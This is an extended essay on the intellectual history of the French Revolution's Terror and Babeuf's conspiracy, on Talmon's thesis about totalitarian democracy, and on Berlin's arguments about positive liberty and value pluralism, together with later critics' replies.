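Some of what the government did looks very ordinary in this light. The October decree that made the government revolutionary until the peace was largely about food. According to Alpha History's *The National Convention creates emergency government (1793)*, the decree provided for requisitions to feed the departments that could not feed themselves, and ordered a year's supplies for Paris. It also put garrisons in rebellious cities, at the expense of the rich, until the peace.

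The Jacobins were also under pressure from below. Paris was divided into forty-eight sections, whose assemblies could bring armed men onto the streets, and the sections wanted cheap bread and the punishment of hoarders. The Jacobins had at first defended free trade in grain, but they accepted maximum prices because their supporters insisted. The historian Michel Vovelle, whom Muraca follows here, concluded that Jacobinism was an ethic before it was an ideology. Its programme changed repeatedly with events, while its code of virtue, which made suspicion one of a good citizen's duties, stayed fixed. This seems right, and it means that the Jacobins, whom Talmon describes as believers in a single correct pattern for society, were surprisingly willing to change that pattern.

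A private note that Robespierre wrote during the rising against the Girondins shows how difficult it can be to separate the two explanations. It begins "There must be one will", which might have come from Talmon's account of the general will. But in the text Alpha History prints, the next lines are about the foreign war, the rebellions in Marseille, Bordeaux and Lyon, and the need to rally the people against the bourgeoisie. In those circumstances, someone with no political philosophy might also have wanted a single will in Paris.

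Circumstances do not explain everything, though, because people have to interpret them. Robespierre believed that foreigners were behind the bread queues. He said in December that the people found bread only when foreigners wanted them to have it. Bad harvests, a war and a collapsing currency would have been enough to explain the queues. A government that blames a shortage on conspirators will look for conspirators as well as grain.

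### Whom did the courts kill?

The American historian Donald Greer tried to settle part of this argument by counting death sentences. For *The Incidence of the Terror During the French Revolution*, Greer (1935) went through the records of the courts and military commissions and found 16,594. Later historians have disagreed about most aspects of the Terror but still use his figures, as the extracts in a University of Trieste handout, *Contabilità numerica delle vittime e recenti definizioni del Terrore*, show.

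Workers made up about 31 per cent of the victims Greer counted and peasants 28 per cent, against a little over 8 per cent for nobles and 6.5 per cent for clergy. He concluded from the indictments that the Terror was political repression aimed at people who opposed the Revolution in act or word. About 93 per cent of those condemned were charged with sedition or another counter-revolutionary offence, including about 72 per cent charged with sedition.

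Roughly half of the Terror's death sentences came from the west, where the Vendée revolt was, and about a fifth from the rebellious south-east. Paris had some 2,600, or 16 per cent. Tackett (2015), in *The Coming of the Terror in the French Revolution*, notes that six departments had no executions and that well over a third had fewer than ten. All these places had the same government and heard the same speeches about virtue. If the speeches had been the main cause, the deaths should have been spread much more evenly.

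| | Death sentences |
|---|---|
| Total, 1793–94 | 16,594 |
| Passed in Paris | about 16% |
| Charged with sedition | about 72% |
| Captured armed, or had taken up arms | about 75% |

The last line of the table comes from *Terror* (Biard and Linton, 2021), which draws on Greer's data. One decree explains most of it. On 19 March 1793, days after the Vendée rose, the Convention outlawed rebels and ordered that anyone captured with weapons be executed within twenty-four hours of being condemned. Greer found that this decree led to more executions than all the regime's other laws combined. It was not a product of Jacobin rule, since the Girondins were still in the Convention when it passed and Robespierre was not yet in the government.

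Greer's count covers only death sentences. He estimated that killings without trial and deaths in prison would bring the total to between 35,000 and 40,000. According to Tackett, at least 300,000 suspects were arrested or confined to their homes. An indictment records what a prosecutor alleged, and "sedition" covered opinions as well as acts, so we can't tell from the charges how many of the condemned had done anything dangerous.

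Above all, he left out most of the dead of the Vendée. Martin reports demographic work by Jacques Hussenet and his colleagues that puts the region's losses at about 170,000 people, plus some 30,000 republican soldiers. Many of the Vendéans died in battle or of hunger and disease. But in early 1794, when the Vendéans' main army had already been destroyed, columns of republican troops did far worse than the tribunals ever did. They burned villages across the countryside and killed the people they found, including women and children.

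The killing took place in a war zone, which fits the argument from circumstances, but it continued after the army had won there, which fits Talmon better. Martin compares the western peasants facing Paris with the Irish facing the English. In his view, threatened states often treat distant populations they despise in this way, and distance matters more than the kind of regime. The comparison is a serious problem for the idea that only believers in a perfect society behave like this, since the British government of the 1790s had no such belief.

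The timing of the executions doesn't fully support either side. They peaked in December 1793 and January 1794, just as the revolts were collapsing. François Furet, the French historian who did most to revive the ideological explanation in the 1970s, stressed that repression did not rise and fall with the danger. This isn't very persuasive for the winter peak, because an army has to capture rebels before a court can condemn them. It is much more persuasive for the summer of 1794, when the Paris tribunal went on condemning people at a very high rate for another month after the decisive French victory at Fleurus on 26 June.

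### Fear, reputation and the enemy of humanity

Furet himself explained the Terror by how revolutionaries thought about power. Partisan Review (1992) summarises his view as a series of equations in which the people were the Convention, the Convention was the Committee of Public Safety, and the Committee was Robespierre. Anyone who accepted all three had to regard an organised minority as an attack on the nation. The Jacobins exempted themselves because they did not consider themselves a party. This explanation is close to Talmon's, but it puts less weight on a future paradise and more on the claim to speak for the people now. Its weakness is that the equations had been available since 1789, whereas the mass executions came only after the war and the revolts had begun.

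Timothy Tackett tried to explain that delay by asking how hopeful reformers became terrorists. In the letters they wrote as events unfolded, he found a growing fear of conspiracy, which rumour magnified and real betrayals made more believable. The king had tried to flee the country in June 1791 after swearing to accept the Revolution, and Dumouriez deserted. Tackett argues that these experiences made state violence on a huge scale seem almost inevitable and necessary. The revolutionaries he describes were convinced that somebody was about to murder them, but not especially sure of a perfect future.

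Marisa Linton's *Choosing Terror* (2013) examines the Jacobin leaders. A revolutionary politician had to show that his virtue was authentic, meaning that he cared only for the public good and wanted nothing for himself. Because a good actor could imitate virtue, colleagues looked for signs such as who he dined with, how he had paid for his house and whether he had once been friendly with a traitor. Danton, who liked money and good dinners, was easy to attack on these grounds. After the Convention removed its members' immunity from arrest in April 1793, deputies knew that they could be arrested too, and denouncing a friend could be a way of staying alive.

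If Linton is right, the Jacobins were certain that virtue was what counted but desperately uncertain about who had it, and each of them had reason to worry about how his own would look to the others. She and Michel Biard also reject both of the traditional explanations of the Terror. They write that "Robespierre was no Stalin" and do not accept that the Terror was a model for twentieth-century totalitarianism, or that circumstances forced the revolutionaries into terror.

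Dan Edelstein, in *The Terror of Natural Right* (2009), traced the violence to ideas about natural law rather than to the general will. Many eighteenth-century lawyers held that nature supplies laws, and that someone who grossly violates them, such as a pirate or a tyrant, becomes an enemy of the human race whom anyone may kill. Saint-Just argued this way at the king's trial when he said that the Convention had to fight Louis as an enemy rather than judge him as a citizen. Edelstein sees the same reasoning in the decree of March 1793 that outlawed rebels and in the law of 22 Prairial. This reasoning explains the killing, which the general will does not. Forcing a man to be free is meant to bring him back into line as a member of the community, but an enemy of humanity has no place in it and can only be killed.

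### How much does certainty explain?

The Jacobins' certainty of their virtue probably explains little about most of the executions Greer counted. Three-quarters of the victims had carried arms against the Republic or were caught armed, and eighteenth-century governments of every kind executed armed rebels. Certainty explains more about the smaller group who had not rebelled. McPhee considers about one in eleven of the executions effectively political, meaning that the victims were accused, with more or less proof, of counter-revolutionary activity in wartime. The smaller group also includes the deputies executed for their opinions and the people condemned under a law that made spreading discouragement a crime.

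Certainty also helps to explain why the Terror was so hard to stop. Leaders who think they might be wrong usually want a way to find out, such as an election, a free newspaper or a defence lawyer. By the summer of 1794 the Jacobins had suspended or frightened away all of these. They had only their own consciences to judge by, and they believed it was right to continue.

But the speeches contain at least as much fear as hope, often from the same speaker. In early March 1794 Saint-Just proposed giving the property of the Revolution's enemies to the poor, and told the Convention that "Happiness is a new idea in Europe!" (Alpha History, *Saint-Just proposes the Laws of Ventôse (1794)*). About ten days later, in *Rapport sur les Factions de l'Etranger*, he warned it of a foreign plot to destroy the Republic through corruption and to starve Paris. In the February speech Robespierre said that the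 revolutionaries must stifle the Republic's enemies "or perish with them".

Fear gives people a deadline that hope alone does not. Someone who merely hopes for a perfect society can wait another year for his neighbours to come round. If he believes that conspirators will open the gates to the Austrians next week, he thinks he must silence them now, and a mistaken arrest seems a minor harm. Talmon did say that totalitarian democrats regard their perfect order as urgent, but he had less to say about people who think they are about to be destroyed. By 1793 many Jacobins seem to have thought this, and some of what they feared was real.

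Fear and certainty also made each other worse. A government that doesn't doubt its own virtue looks for somebody else to blame when bread runs short or a battle goes badly, and each traitor it discovers gives it a reason to expect more. Frightened governments without this confidence have done terrible things too, but they can more easily admit afterwards that they panicked. Robespierre died before he could look back on the Terror, but Gracchus Babeuf, a radical journalist who had welcomed his fall, later decided that Robespierre had been right.

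## What did Babeuf's conspirators add, and does Talmon's line of descent hold?

Babeuf's new respect for Robespierre drew him into a plot to finish what Robespierre had started. Talmon gave the last third of *The Origins* to this plot because he thought its members had made a doctrine out of what the Jacobins had improvised. The Jacobins had shelved the constitution of 1793 until the peace, but the plotters of 1796 would have delayed it even in peacetime, because they thought the French were not yet fit to choose their own government.

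### The Conspiracy of the Equals

François-Noël Babeuf (1760–1797) came from Picardy, where he had made his living searching old records for what peasants owed their lords. He renamed himself Gracchus after the Roman brothers who had tried to give land to the poor. As Lehning recounts in *Buonarroti's Ideas on Communism and Dictatorship*, in 1791 Babeuf wanted to divide the land equally, but by the end of 1795 he had decided that inequality would return the day after the division. He now wanted nobody to own land.

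Babeuf's chief ally was Filippo Buonarroti (1761–1837), a Tuscan nobleman and admirer of Robespierre who had run a conquered Italian district for the French Republic. They met in 1795 in a Paris prison, where the men who had overthrown Robespierre were holding his sympathisers.

France soon had a new constitution, which favoured men of property and put a five-man Directory in charge. In late March 1796 Babeuf and three friends set up a rival Secret Directory, which Buonarroti joined within days. Its seven members, as he recalled in *Buonarroti's History of Babeuf's Conspiracy*, appointed an agent for each of the twelve districts of Paris and five more for the troops. They put up posters, sent pamphlets into the barracks and met most evenings wherever Babeuf was hiding. They were very short of money, and the largest sum they ever had was 240 francs, from the envoy of a friendly republic.

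On the day of the rising, anyone who gave or carried out an order in the government's name would face immediate death. The poor would move into the houses of the people's enemies and get their pawned belongings back free. The conspirators meant to go on to build a national community that would own the land, feed, clothe and house its members, and expect work from everyone able to do it. Buonarroti thought three or four hours of work a day would be enough.

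Nobody would have had to join immediately, but people who kept their property would have paid crushing taxes, held no office and lived almost as "a suspected class of foreigners" until they emigrated or gave in. Buonarroti called giving in under these conditions "voluntary adhesion".

Georges Grisel, a captain whom the conspirators had trusted to win over the soldiers camped at Grenelle, betrayed them, and the police arrested Babeuf and Buonarroti on 10 May 1796. Lehning thinks the government had been in real danger, but Parisians hardly reacted to the arrests. The following year a high court at Vendôme sent Babeuf and his fellow conspirator Augustin Darthé to the guillotine, and Buonarroti went to prison. Bronterre O'Brien, who translated Buonarroti's book into English, prints an exchange in which a judge asks Buonarroti why he conspired and he answers, "The love of mankind." The exchange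 may be embellished, since Lehning notes that the accused denied having planned a rising.

### Why there would be no election

Buonarroti was frank about why the conspirators did not want an immediate vote. They intended to bring back the constitution of 1793, which gave citizens the right to reject laws, but somebody had to govern immediately after the rising, and elections take time to organise. That was a sensible reason for a short delay, but the conspirators argued for a longer one than the elections required. They believed that inequality leaves most people ignorant, credulous and exhausted by work, so that a few crafty men can win their votes and use office to keep things as they are. A people brought up in this way was "but poorly qualified to make a useful choice". Buonarroti explained in a footnote that certain wise and courageous citizens, who had thrown off the prejudices of their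 age, should choose the leaders.

They also argued for letting Paris decide on behalf of France. They reasoned that only people who live near a tyrant can overthrow him, and that whoever does so must also choose what replaces him, because a country can't do without a government. The victorious crowd would have met in the Place de la Révolution to approve a new assembly, with one reliable democrat from each department, from a list that Buonarroti had drawn up in advance. In the five steps from certainty to coercion, the believer thinks either that only his group can see the truth or that only his group can act on it, and the conspirators believed both.

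Talmon saw this as the moment when popular sovereignty was finally combined with the rule of a single party. A provisional dictatorship of the enlightened allows sincere democrats to refuse to hold an election, because they tell themselves that they are protecting a later, better one in which the voters will know their own minds.

The argument has some merit. A labourer who will lose his cottage if he votes against his landlord is hardly choosing freely, and he may need a secret ballot or a secure tenancy before his vote means much. But one can specify those reforms in advance and check whether they have happened, whereas the conspirators were waiting for a change in people's characters, which is harder to define or check.

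The conspirators planned some checks on power. The crowd's decree would have required the new assembly to report to the nation within a year, though it did not specify what the nation could do if it disliked the report. In the finished republic, local assemblies of citizens would have voted on laws and proposed their own, and a special body would have watched for legislators who took too much power. But committed revolutionaries would have filled all the public offices at first, and ordinary elections to them would have begun only "in proportion to the progress of national regeneration". Buonarroti did not say when this would happen or how an outsider could recognise it. Even afterwards, the people would not have been free to vote against equality, which for the conspirators meant common ownership.

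Suppose a will leaves a house to a boy of fifteen and puts his uncle in charge of it until he is twenty-one. Even if the uncle is foolish or dishonest, he has to hand over the house on a known date. If his control instead lasts "until the boy is sensible", and he decides what counts as sensible, he may still have the house when his nephew is forty. He can treat each request for it as a sign that his nephew isn't ready.

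The proposal that sounded most sinister would have dealt with part of this problem. Darthé and another member, Debon, wanted a single dictator whose term would be limited in advance. The others feared that he might abuse his power and would look too much like a king, so they rejected the proposal, including its fixed term, in favor of a small group.

Buonarroti was also inconsistent about the people's judgment. He wanted to keep the constitution of 1793 partly because the nation had approved it almost unanimously, yet he believed the French could not be trusted to choose deputies in 1796. He thought the fall of Robespierre had damaged public spirit, but the voters of 1793 had grown up under a king and an aristocracy, which by his own theory should have damaged it more.

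At least one conspirator saw the danger. Bodson, an agent of the Secret Directory, objected when Babeuf held up Robespierre as a hero for everyone to rally round. In a letter that Lehning quotes, Bodson granted that the people had been happier under the revolutionary government. But he wrote that it had stripped them of all their sovereignty, and that they could not even choose a poor-relief officer.

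### Buonarroti's readers

Buonarroti published his history in Brussels in 1828 and passed on its ideas through the secret societies he ran. When the German poet Heinrich Heine visited workshops in a poor district of Paris in 1840, he found the men reading Buonarroti's book alongside Robespierre's speeches. *Neither Jacobin nor Utopian* (1996) quotes Heine's remark that such writings "smell of blood".

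Auguste Blanqui, the best-known French conspirator of the next generation, adopted both the idea of a provisional dictatorship and the earlier conspirators' reasons for it. After the revolution of February 1848, he opposed holding early elections because he thought that provincial voters, after fifty years under the Church and other reactionary forces, would vote against their own interests. The elections did produce a largely conservative assembly. Some twenty years later, in a passage Lehning quotes, Blanqui wrote that one year of Parisian dictatorship in 1848 would have spared France the quarter-century that followed. He added that nobody should hesitate if it took ten years next time, though nobody had agreed on what would end the dictatorship.

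Karl Marx read Buonarroti in 1844 and planned a German edition with Friedrich Engels. They kept the idea of a revolutionary dictatorship but did not think a minority could seize the state whenever it liked. Their "dictatorship of the proletariat" meant rule by a whole class, which economic development would bring to power. Lehning finds no link between Buonarroti's social ideas and Marxism apart from the dictatorship. Buonarroti based his communism on virtue and had no interest in industrial growth. Lehning thinks the Bolsheviks later gave their party the role that Buonarroti had given to wise and courageous citizens. Fishman, in *Noel 'Gracchus' Babeuf, Prophet of Elitism*, also says the legend of Babeuf inspired the makers of the Bolshevik Revolution.

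Talmon's line of descent holds for this idea at least, because people read Buonarroti's book and repeated its argument. Other readers rejected the argument. Étienne Cabet, a French communist to whom Buonarroti gave a copy, accepted nearly all the book's principles but was convinced that a minority could not establish them by violence. O'Brien, a leader of the Chartists, who campaigned for the vote for British working men, believed the Creator had destined the human race for common ownership once people were good enough. But he wrote in his notes to the translation that imposing it by law would "subject the whole to the opinions of a sect". Buonarroti himself recognised that Robert Owen, who was founding model communities in Britain and America, was working towards the same society by preaching and example.

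Cabet and O'Brien seem to have been no less certain than Blanqui about where humanity should go, but they disagreed with him about whether anyone had the right to take it there by force. This suggests that certainty about the goal was not enough to produce the dictatorship.

### What Talmon's later volumes changed

Talmon planned two sequels to *The Origins*, one on western Europe in the nineteenth century and one on Russia and eastern Europe up to his own day. The first, *Political Messianism* (1960), runs to the revolutions of 1848. It covers socialists such as Saint-Simon, Fourier and Marx, and also Giuseppe Mazzini, who preached Italian unity. Talmon had come to think that people could expect salvation from a nation as well as from a classless society, and he even included Moses Hess, an early advocate of Zionism, Talmon's own movement.

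Talmon's *The Myth of the Nation and the Vision of Revolution* appeared in 1981, the year after he died. The political theorist John Dunn, reviewing it in the *London Review of Books*, complained that it treated Russia and eastern Europe after 1918 very lightly and stopped in the early 1920s. He also thought it rash of Talmon to widen an already enormous subject. The book gives much more weight to nationalism and stresses that Nazi and Fascist movements, too, offered "a form of democratic participation".

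This answered the old complaint that Talmon had left out the dictatorships of the Right, but it also weakened his original explanation. In the first book he had traced dictatorship to too much trust in reason, but the nationalists of the later books often rebelled against reason. Dubnov points out that Talmon never settled whether political messianism grew out of the Enlightenment's rationalism or a reaction against it. If both could lead to the same kind of regime, the belief in a natural order was not essential. The rationalists and the nationalists still shared the expectation that politics would soon bring redemption.

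Talmon found this expectation in Israel too. Religious settlers in the West Bank saw God at work in Israel's conquest of the territory in 1967, and the government of the prime minister, Menachem Begin, was building settlements there. In March 1980, three months before his death, Talmon warned Begin in an open letter that the political subjection and national oppression of the Palestinians were "a time bomb".

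### Forerunners and causes

In a 1969 essay, the historian Quentin Skinner attacked the habit of treating past thinkers as "forerunners" who anticipated doctrines they could not have heard of. Much of Talmon's story looks vulnerable to this objection. A historian who reads Morelly with Stalin in mind, for example, will notice the cave for people who want to bring back property, but may miss what Morelly meant his contemporaries to learn from the book. The objection has less force after 1828, because Blanqui knew Buonarroti and used his argument.

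George Sabine doubted that ideas alone could explain a regime, and he also thought Talmon exaggerated how rigidly belief in a natural order was tied to totalitarianism. The American Revolution would have been a good test. Its leaders appealed to self-evident truths and the laws of nature, fought a long war, set up a new political order, and then handed over power after elections. But Talmon left America out, as Dubnov relates in summarising work by the historian Eran Shalev. The Oxford political philosopher John Plamenatz wrote of the second volume that Talmon "spoils his case by trying to prove too much".

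Talmon's defence, in the introduction to *The Origins*, was that he was tracing something like the attitudes a religion produces, rather than a single doctrine passed from one book to the next. He thought that Jacobins, followers of Babeuf and Blanqui, and communists might disagree with one another and still belong to one faith. This is a fair reply to anyone who merely lists the differences between Robespierre and Lenin, but it makes the thesis hard to test, because almost any two revolutionaries will share some attitudes.

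Talmon was also candid about his method, saying in a lecture published in 1957 that no historian can be a complete rationalist and that a historian "must be something of a poet". He thought skill in catching inaccuracies was of little help with ultimate causes. That may be true of some questions, but careful research can establish who read whom and what they did as a result.

The evidence supports a smaller claim than Talmon's, that an argument for putting off elections until the people are fit for them passed from Buonarroti to Blanqui and, in an altered form, to Marx and the Bolsheviks. To show that this argument helped to cause a dictatorship, Talmon would have had to study the Bolsheviks in power as closely as historians have studied the Terror. For instance, in January 1918 the Bolsheviks closed an elected assembly in which they had no majority, and he would have had to ask how much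 they did so because of the doctrine and how much because they were afraid of losing power. As Dunn noticed, Talmon's last volume barely covers this period.

Berlin's case against certainty depends much less than Talmon's on who read whom, because he traced the danger to a belief about truth that he thought was at least as old as Plato.

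## Why did Berlin think that belief in one true answer invites coercion?

Berlin had two arguments, and it is possible to accept either and reject the other. Readers often treat them as one because *Two Concepts of Liberty* moves from one to the other with little warning. The first argument, about freedom, is that a person who wants to be his own master can end up coerced by someone who claims to be liberating him. The second, about truth, is that someone who expects all good things to fit together in the end may decide that any sacrifice is justified to get there.

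### Two questions about freedom

Berlin distinguished negative liberty from positive liberty. A man has negative liberty to the extent that he can act without interference from others, and positive liberty to the extent that he is his own master rather than controlled by someone or something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Positive and Negative Liberty* points out that T. H. Green and Bernard Bosanquet, whose books many Oxford students read in Berlin's youth, had already used this distinction.

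The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* describes a man driving through town who seems completely free, because nobody forces him to take any turn, but who is hardly in control of himself. He is addicted to cigarettes and is racing to reach the tobacconist before it closes, although the detour will make him miss a train to an appointment he cares about.

People can also have one liberty without the other. A tolerant despot might leave his subjects alone, while an elected assembly might regulate even what its citizens eat. Berlin wanted both liberties and considered positive liberty genuine. He thought it inspired "the most powerful and morally just public movements of our time", by which he meant demands for national and social self-government.

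### How somebody else comes to speak for the real self

The argument from positive liberty starts with people like the smoker. Set out in order, it goes like this:

1. To be free is to be one's own master.
2. A person has a higher self and a lower self, and is his own master only when the higher one rules.
3. The higher self is reason, which gives every rational person the same answer, or else it is some larger whole to which he belongs, such as a nation, a class or a church.
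4. Somebody else can therefore know what his higher self wants, even if he denies it.
5. Whoever makes him do it is carrying out his own will, and so is not coercing him.

The smoker would probably agree with the first two steps himself, at least on the way home, and they give nobody power over him. The third and fourth steps invite coercion because, if they are true, a stranger can find out what he really wants without asking him.

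Immanuel Kant accepted much of this but detested the conclusion. He thought all rational people had the same reason, but denied that there could be experts in morality. In his view, a man is free because he understands for himself why he ought to act in a certain way, and nobody can do that for him. He called paternalism the greatest despotism imaginable. Berlin thought that Kant had nevertheless left room for coercion by conceding that a law takes away none of my rational freedom if I would approve it as a rational being. A legislator can't ask everyone about everything, so he consults his own reason. If I then object to his law, he will conclude that I am being irrational. Johann Gottlieb Fichte, who began as an admirer of Kant, justified compulsion as a kind of education. He taught that the pupil will later see the reasons for what his teacher is doing to him now.

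Berlin called the last step a "monstrous impersonation", because it treats what a man would choose if he were somebody else as what he is choosing now. This differs from ordinary paternalism. Mill would have allowed a passer-by to seize a man about to step onto a collapsing bridge, if there were no time to warn him, on the assumption that he doesn't want to fall into the river. The passer-by is guessing at a wish the man actually has, and the man can tell him afterwards whether he guessed right. Fichte's pupil can't correct his teacher in this way, because the teacher will take any disagreement as a sign that the pupil needs more teaching.

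Berlin thought it mattered a great deal whether a ruler calls coercion a loss of liberty or a form of it, even though the prisoner is locked up either way. If I give up some of my liberty so that other people can eat, I may be doing the right thing, but I have still lost some liberty. A ruler who admits that he is taking liberty away has a reason to take as little as possible and to give it back when he can, but one who believes he is making people freer has no such reason and may well feel that he ought to coerce them more.

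Berlin wrote that the steps from positive liberty to tyranny were "historically and psychologically intelligible" even if they were not logically valid. He admitted that someone could distort negative liberty in the same way, by saying that the self nobody may interfere with is the "real" man hidden inside the visible one. He thought positive liberty had lent itself to this distortion more often because the idea of self-mastery already suggests a man divided in two.

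### One true answer

Dimova-Cookson mentions in *Defending Isaiah Berlin's Distinctions between Negative and Positive Freedoms* that some readers consider Berlin's pluralism and his critique of rationalism a more significant legacy than his work on liberty. Both belong to his second argument, which he put most simply in *The Pursuit of the Ideal*, a 1988 address in Turin.

There Berlin recalled that as a young man he had found the same faith in Tolstoy, Plato, the Stoics and the philosophers of the Enlightenment. It consisted of three assumptions: that every genuine question has one true answer and all other answers are errors, that there is a dependable way to find the true answers, and that the true answers all fit together like the pieces of a jigsaw puzzle. This is monism in its full form. People who held it disagreed about where to look for the answers, some looking in churches and others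 in laboratories, but they did not doubt that the answers existed.

These three assumptions alone don't give anyone a reason to hurt people. To justify bloodshed, a person must also believe that human beings can build the perfect society on earth, that it would be worth any sacrifice, and that he knows how to build it while those who object do not. Berlin wrote that for such an omelette there is "no limit to the number of eggs that should be broken", which is how he understood the reasoning of Lenin, Trotsky and Mao. On that reasoning, hundreds of thousands might have to die so that millions could be happy for all time.

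The belief that the goal justifies any sacrifice is the most dangerous of these, and it can do harm even without certainty. Suppose a ruler thinks that killing 300,000 people would make 100 million people and all their descendants happy for ever. If somebody persuades him that he has only one chance in ten of being right, the expected gain is still enormous, and he can still justify the killing. The 300,000 would be safer if he thought that there were things he must not do to people whatever the benefit, or if he doubted that the benefit was worth so much.

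Berlin gave two replies to the argument that the omelette is worth the broken eggs. He took the first from Alexander Herzen, a Russian radical who wrote after the failed revolutions of 1848. Herzen compared people who are told to live for progress to slaves hauling a barge through mud, with a promise of future progress painted on the front. He thought an infinitely distant goal is a trap, and that a labourer should at least have his wages or some pleasure in the work. Berlin's second reply was that we can be sure only of the sacrifice. The eggs are broken, and "the habit of breaking them grows, but the omelette ...". He still allowed that coercion for a near goal may be justified if people's plight is desperate enough, and that even revolutions and assassinations may sometimes be necessary, though he warned that they seldom have the results people expect.

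Berlin also argued that a perfect society is impossible because the values it is supposed to combine conflict with one another. He had learned this, to his surprise, from Machiavelli, who admired the proud, warlike virtues of republican Rome and saw that a state which wanted them could not also have the Christian virtues of humility and acceptance of suffering. Machiavelli thought that one had to choose between the two, but he did not say that the Christian virtues were false.

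Berlin called this idea pluralism, and philosophers now usually call it value pluralism. It holds that genuine values can conflict, and that choosing between them may involve real loss. A judge sentencing a frightened nineteen-year-old burglar, for instance, may have to choose between justice and mercy, and will give up something worth having either way. Berlin thought that if somebody promises a world in which justice and mercy never conflict, those words must mean something different there. He also insisted that pluralism is not relativism. A relativist treats a difference in values like your preference for champagne and mine for coffee, with nothing more to be said about it. But a pluralist thinks he can understand why someone would live by other values and still condemn him for it.

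In 1958 Berlin called the belief in a final harmony "demonstrably false", but he did not prove this. He gave many examples of conflicting values, though a monist can reply to each that we have not thought about it hard enough. Much of his warning holds even if the monist is right. Herzen's complaint about distant goals doesn't depend on pluralism. Neither does Berlin's more practical point that every solution creates new needs and problems, so that children who have what their grandparents fought for will soon want something else.

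### Tolerant monists and ruthless pluralists

Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, was about as thorough a monist as one could find. He thought that only pleasure and the absence of pain were good in themselves, and that a legislator could in principle add them up. He also thought that grown men were usually the best judges of their own pleasures. In the 1780s, when English law still punished sex between men with death, he wrote an essay arguing that it should not be a crime, though he didn't dare publish it. He was tolerant because of his single standard of value, since he could find nobody whom the act hurt. Berlin credits Bentham with repeating, almost alone, that every law takes away some liberty, even if it increases liberty on the whole.

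T. H. Green is a harder case for Berlin's first argument, because he believed in positive liberty and in a rational self that wants the common good. He used these ideas to defend factory laws and compulsory schooling, and he also wanted restrictions on the sale of alcohol. But he was a parliamentary liberal all his life, and Berlin called his liberalism "mild and humane".

People can also favor coercion without believing in one true answer. Berlin learned pluralism from Machiavelli, who recommended force and fraud to rulers who wanted to restore a state. Machiavelli saw that no one could follow both Roman and Christian morality, and he chose the Roman one and accepted what it required. Berlin also describes a dictator who has given up on reason altogether and thinks of himself as an artist, with humanity as his raw material. The dictator prefers his own vision to other people's, but he doesn't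 believe it is the one correct way to live.

A less flamboyant pluralist could be nearly as bad. A governor might close the newspapers in his province after a riot and tell the editors that a free press and public order are both good, that no scale exists for weighing one against the other, and that he has chosen order. He could be sincerely sorry about their loss. If the editors appealed to pluralism, he could reply that he agrees with all of it.

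So pluralism removes one excuse for coercion, the belief that nothing of value is being lost or that a perfect future will make up for the loss. The governor does not need that excuse, and monism supplies it only to those who also think their one true answer can be imposed by force. Bentham and many religious believers have denied that it can.

### Does Berlin need two concepts of liberty?

The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor agreed with Berlin that there were two families of ideas about freedom, but thought that liberals were defending the cruder one. In *What's wrong with negative liberty* (2012), which first appeared in 1979, he compared London with communist Albania, which had banned religion but had very few traffic lights. If freedom means only that nobody stops us from doing things, and we measure it by counting how often we are stopped, a Londoner who waits at a dozen red lights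 a day might be less free than an Albanian who is forbidden to pray. Taylor considered this absurd because religion matters more than driving without stopping, and he argued that we have to rank people's purposes to say so.

Taylor argued that once we rank our purposes, we have to admit that a person's own feelings can get in his way. A man who is terrified of public speaking may lose the career he most wants even though nobody interferes with him. He may also be wrong about what matters to him. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Taylor thought that even Mill had relied on ideas of self-development that go beyond the absence of obstacles.

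In a footnote to the lecture, Berlin had already said that the extent of a person's freedom depends partly on how important the open possibilities are in his plan of life. This answers the objection about traffic lights, but not the one about the frightened speaker, whom Berlin would have called unhappy or inhibited but not unfree. Taylor denied that he was helping the dictator. He argued that a man can be mistaken about his own purposes without any official knowing better, because people differ in what fulfils them and no doctrine could tell the official what each of them needs. This seems right, and it suggests rejecting the argument about the real self at its third and fourth steps. Berlin's admirers have sometimes rejected the first step instead, by giving up positive liberty altogether, which needlessly leaves them unable to count the smoker and the speaker as unfree.

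MacCallum (1967), in *Negative and Positive Freedom*, denied that there were two concepts of freedom. He argued that every intelligible claim about freedom has the same three parts: somebody is free from something to do or become something. If we say that Smith is free to leave the country, we probably mean that no law forbids it, but he may have promised to stay or be unable to afford the ticket. Whether he is "really" free depends on which obstacles we are talking about. Even "freedom from hunger", a popular phrase in Franklin Roosevelt's time, fits this pattern, because Roosevelt wanted people to be free from the economic and political barriers that kept them from getting enough to eat.

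According to MacCallum, the writers whom Berlin sorted into two camps disagreed about what belonged in the three places, above all about who the "somebody" was. They also did not stay in their camps. John Locke, supposedly a model defender of negative liberty, wrote that a law which only fences us off from bogs and precipices hardly deserves to be called confinement. Berlin quotes the same remark among the sayings of people who confused liberty with obedience to reason.

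The historian Quentin Skinner defended Berlin in *A Third Concept of Liberty*, published in the London Review of Books. He granted that Berlin made several false starts in explaining positive liberty, and that Berlin's account of negative liberty was very close to MacCallum's formula. But he thought Berlin had shown that there was a rival concept. For someone like Green or Bosanquet, a free person has actually become what a human being ought to be. This is a condition he has reached, and it is awkward to restate as the removal of an obstacle.

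Berlin's argument does not depend much on who wins this dispute. MacCallum wanted people to argue about what a person is instead of about the word "freedom", and Berlin had already written in the lecture that ideas of freedom "directly derive from views of what constitutes a self". But MacCallum was more willing to consider wider versions of the self. He pointed out that families and nations do form people, and that someone may reasonably feel that an attack on his nation is an attack on him. He thought Berlin had been too quick to dismiss the claim of colonial peoples that they were freer under a harsh ruler of their own than under a kindly foreign one. Berlin put this claim down mainly to a desire for recognition, which he respected but did not want to call liberty, while MacCallum wanted to hear their reasons before judging it.

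### Dworkin and the unity of value

Ronald Dworkin, an American legal philosopher, rejected the basis of the second argument. In a 2001 essay and then in *Justice for Hedgehogs* (2011), he defended the unity of value, the view that our values, properly understood, support one another. He pointed out that Berlin's conflicts depend on how one defines the values. If liberty is the ability to do whatever one likes without interference, then the law against murder reduces it. Dworkin thought that no one feels he has lost something valuable because he may not kill his critics, and concluded that this was a poor definition. If liberty is instead the freedom to do as one likes with what is rightfully one's own, while respecting the rights of others, then a fair tax does not reduce it, and the conflict between liberty and equality may disappear.

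He also turned Berlin's moral argument around: comfortable people have used the idea that values conflict to excuse their crimes, just as tyrants have used the idea that values harmonize. When a rich country leaves poor people without medical care, its politicians can say that equality and liberty are both noble values but that, regrettably, one cannot have everything.

Bernard Williams, an English philosopher and a friend of Berlin's, thought Dworkin's definition of liberty was too convenient. If a government takes a man's land for a hospital, it may be acting justly, and he may even agree that it is. He can still feel that he has lost some freedom. Williams held that a political theory ought to take such feelings seriously, and should not define liberty in a way that leaves the man with nothing to complain of.

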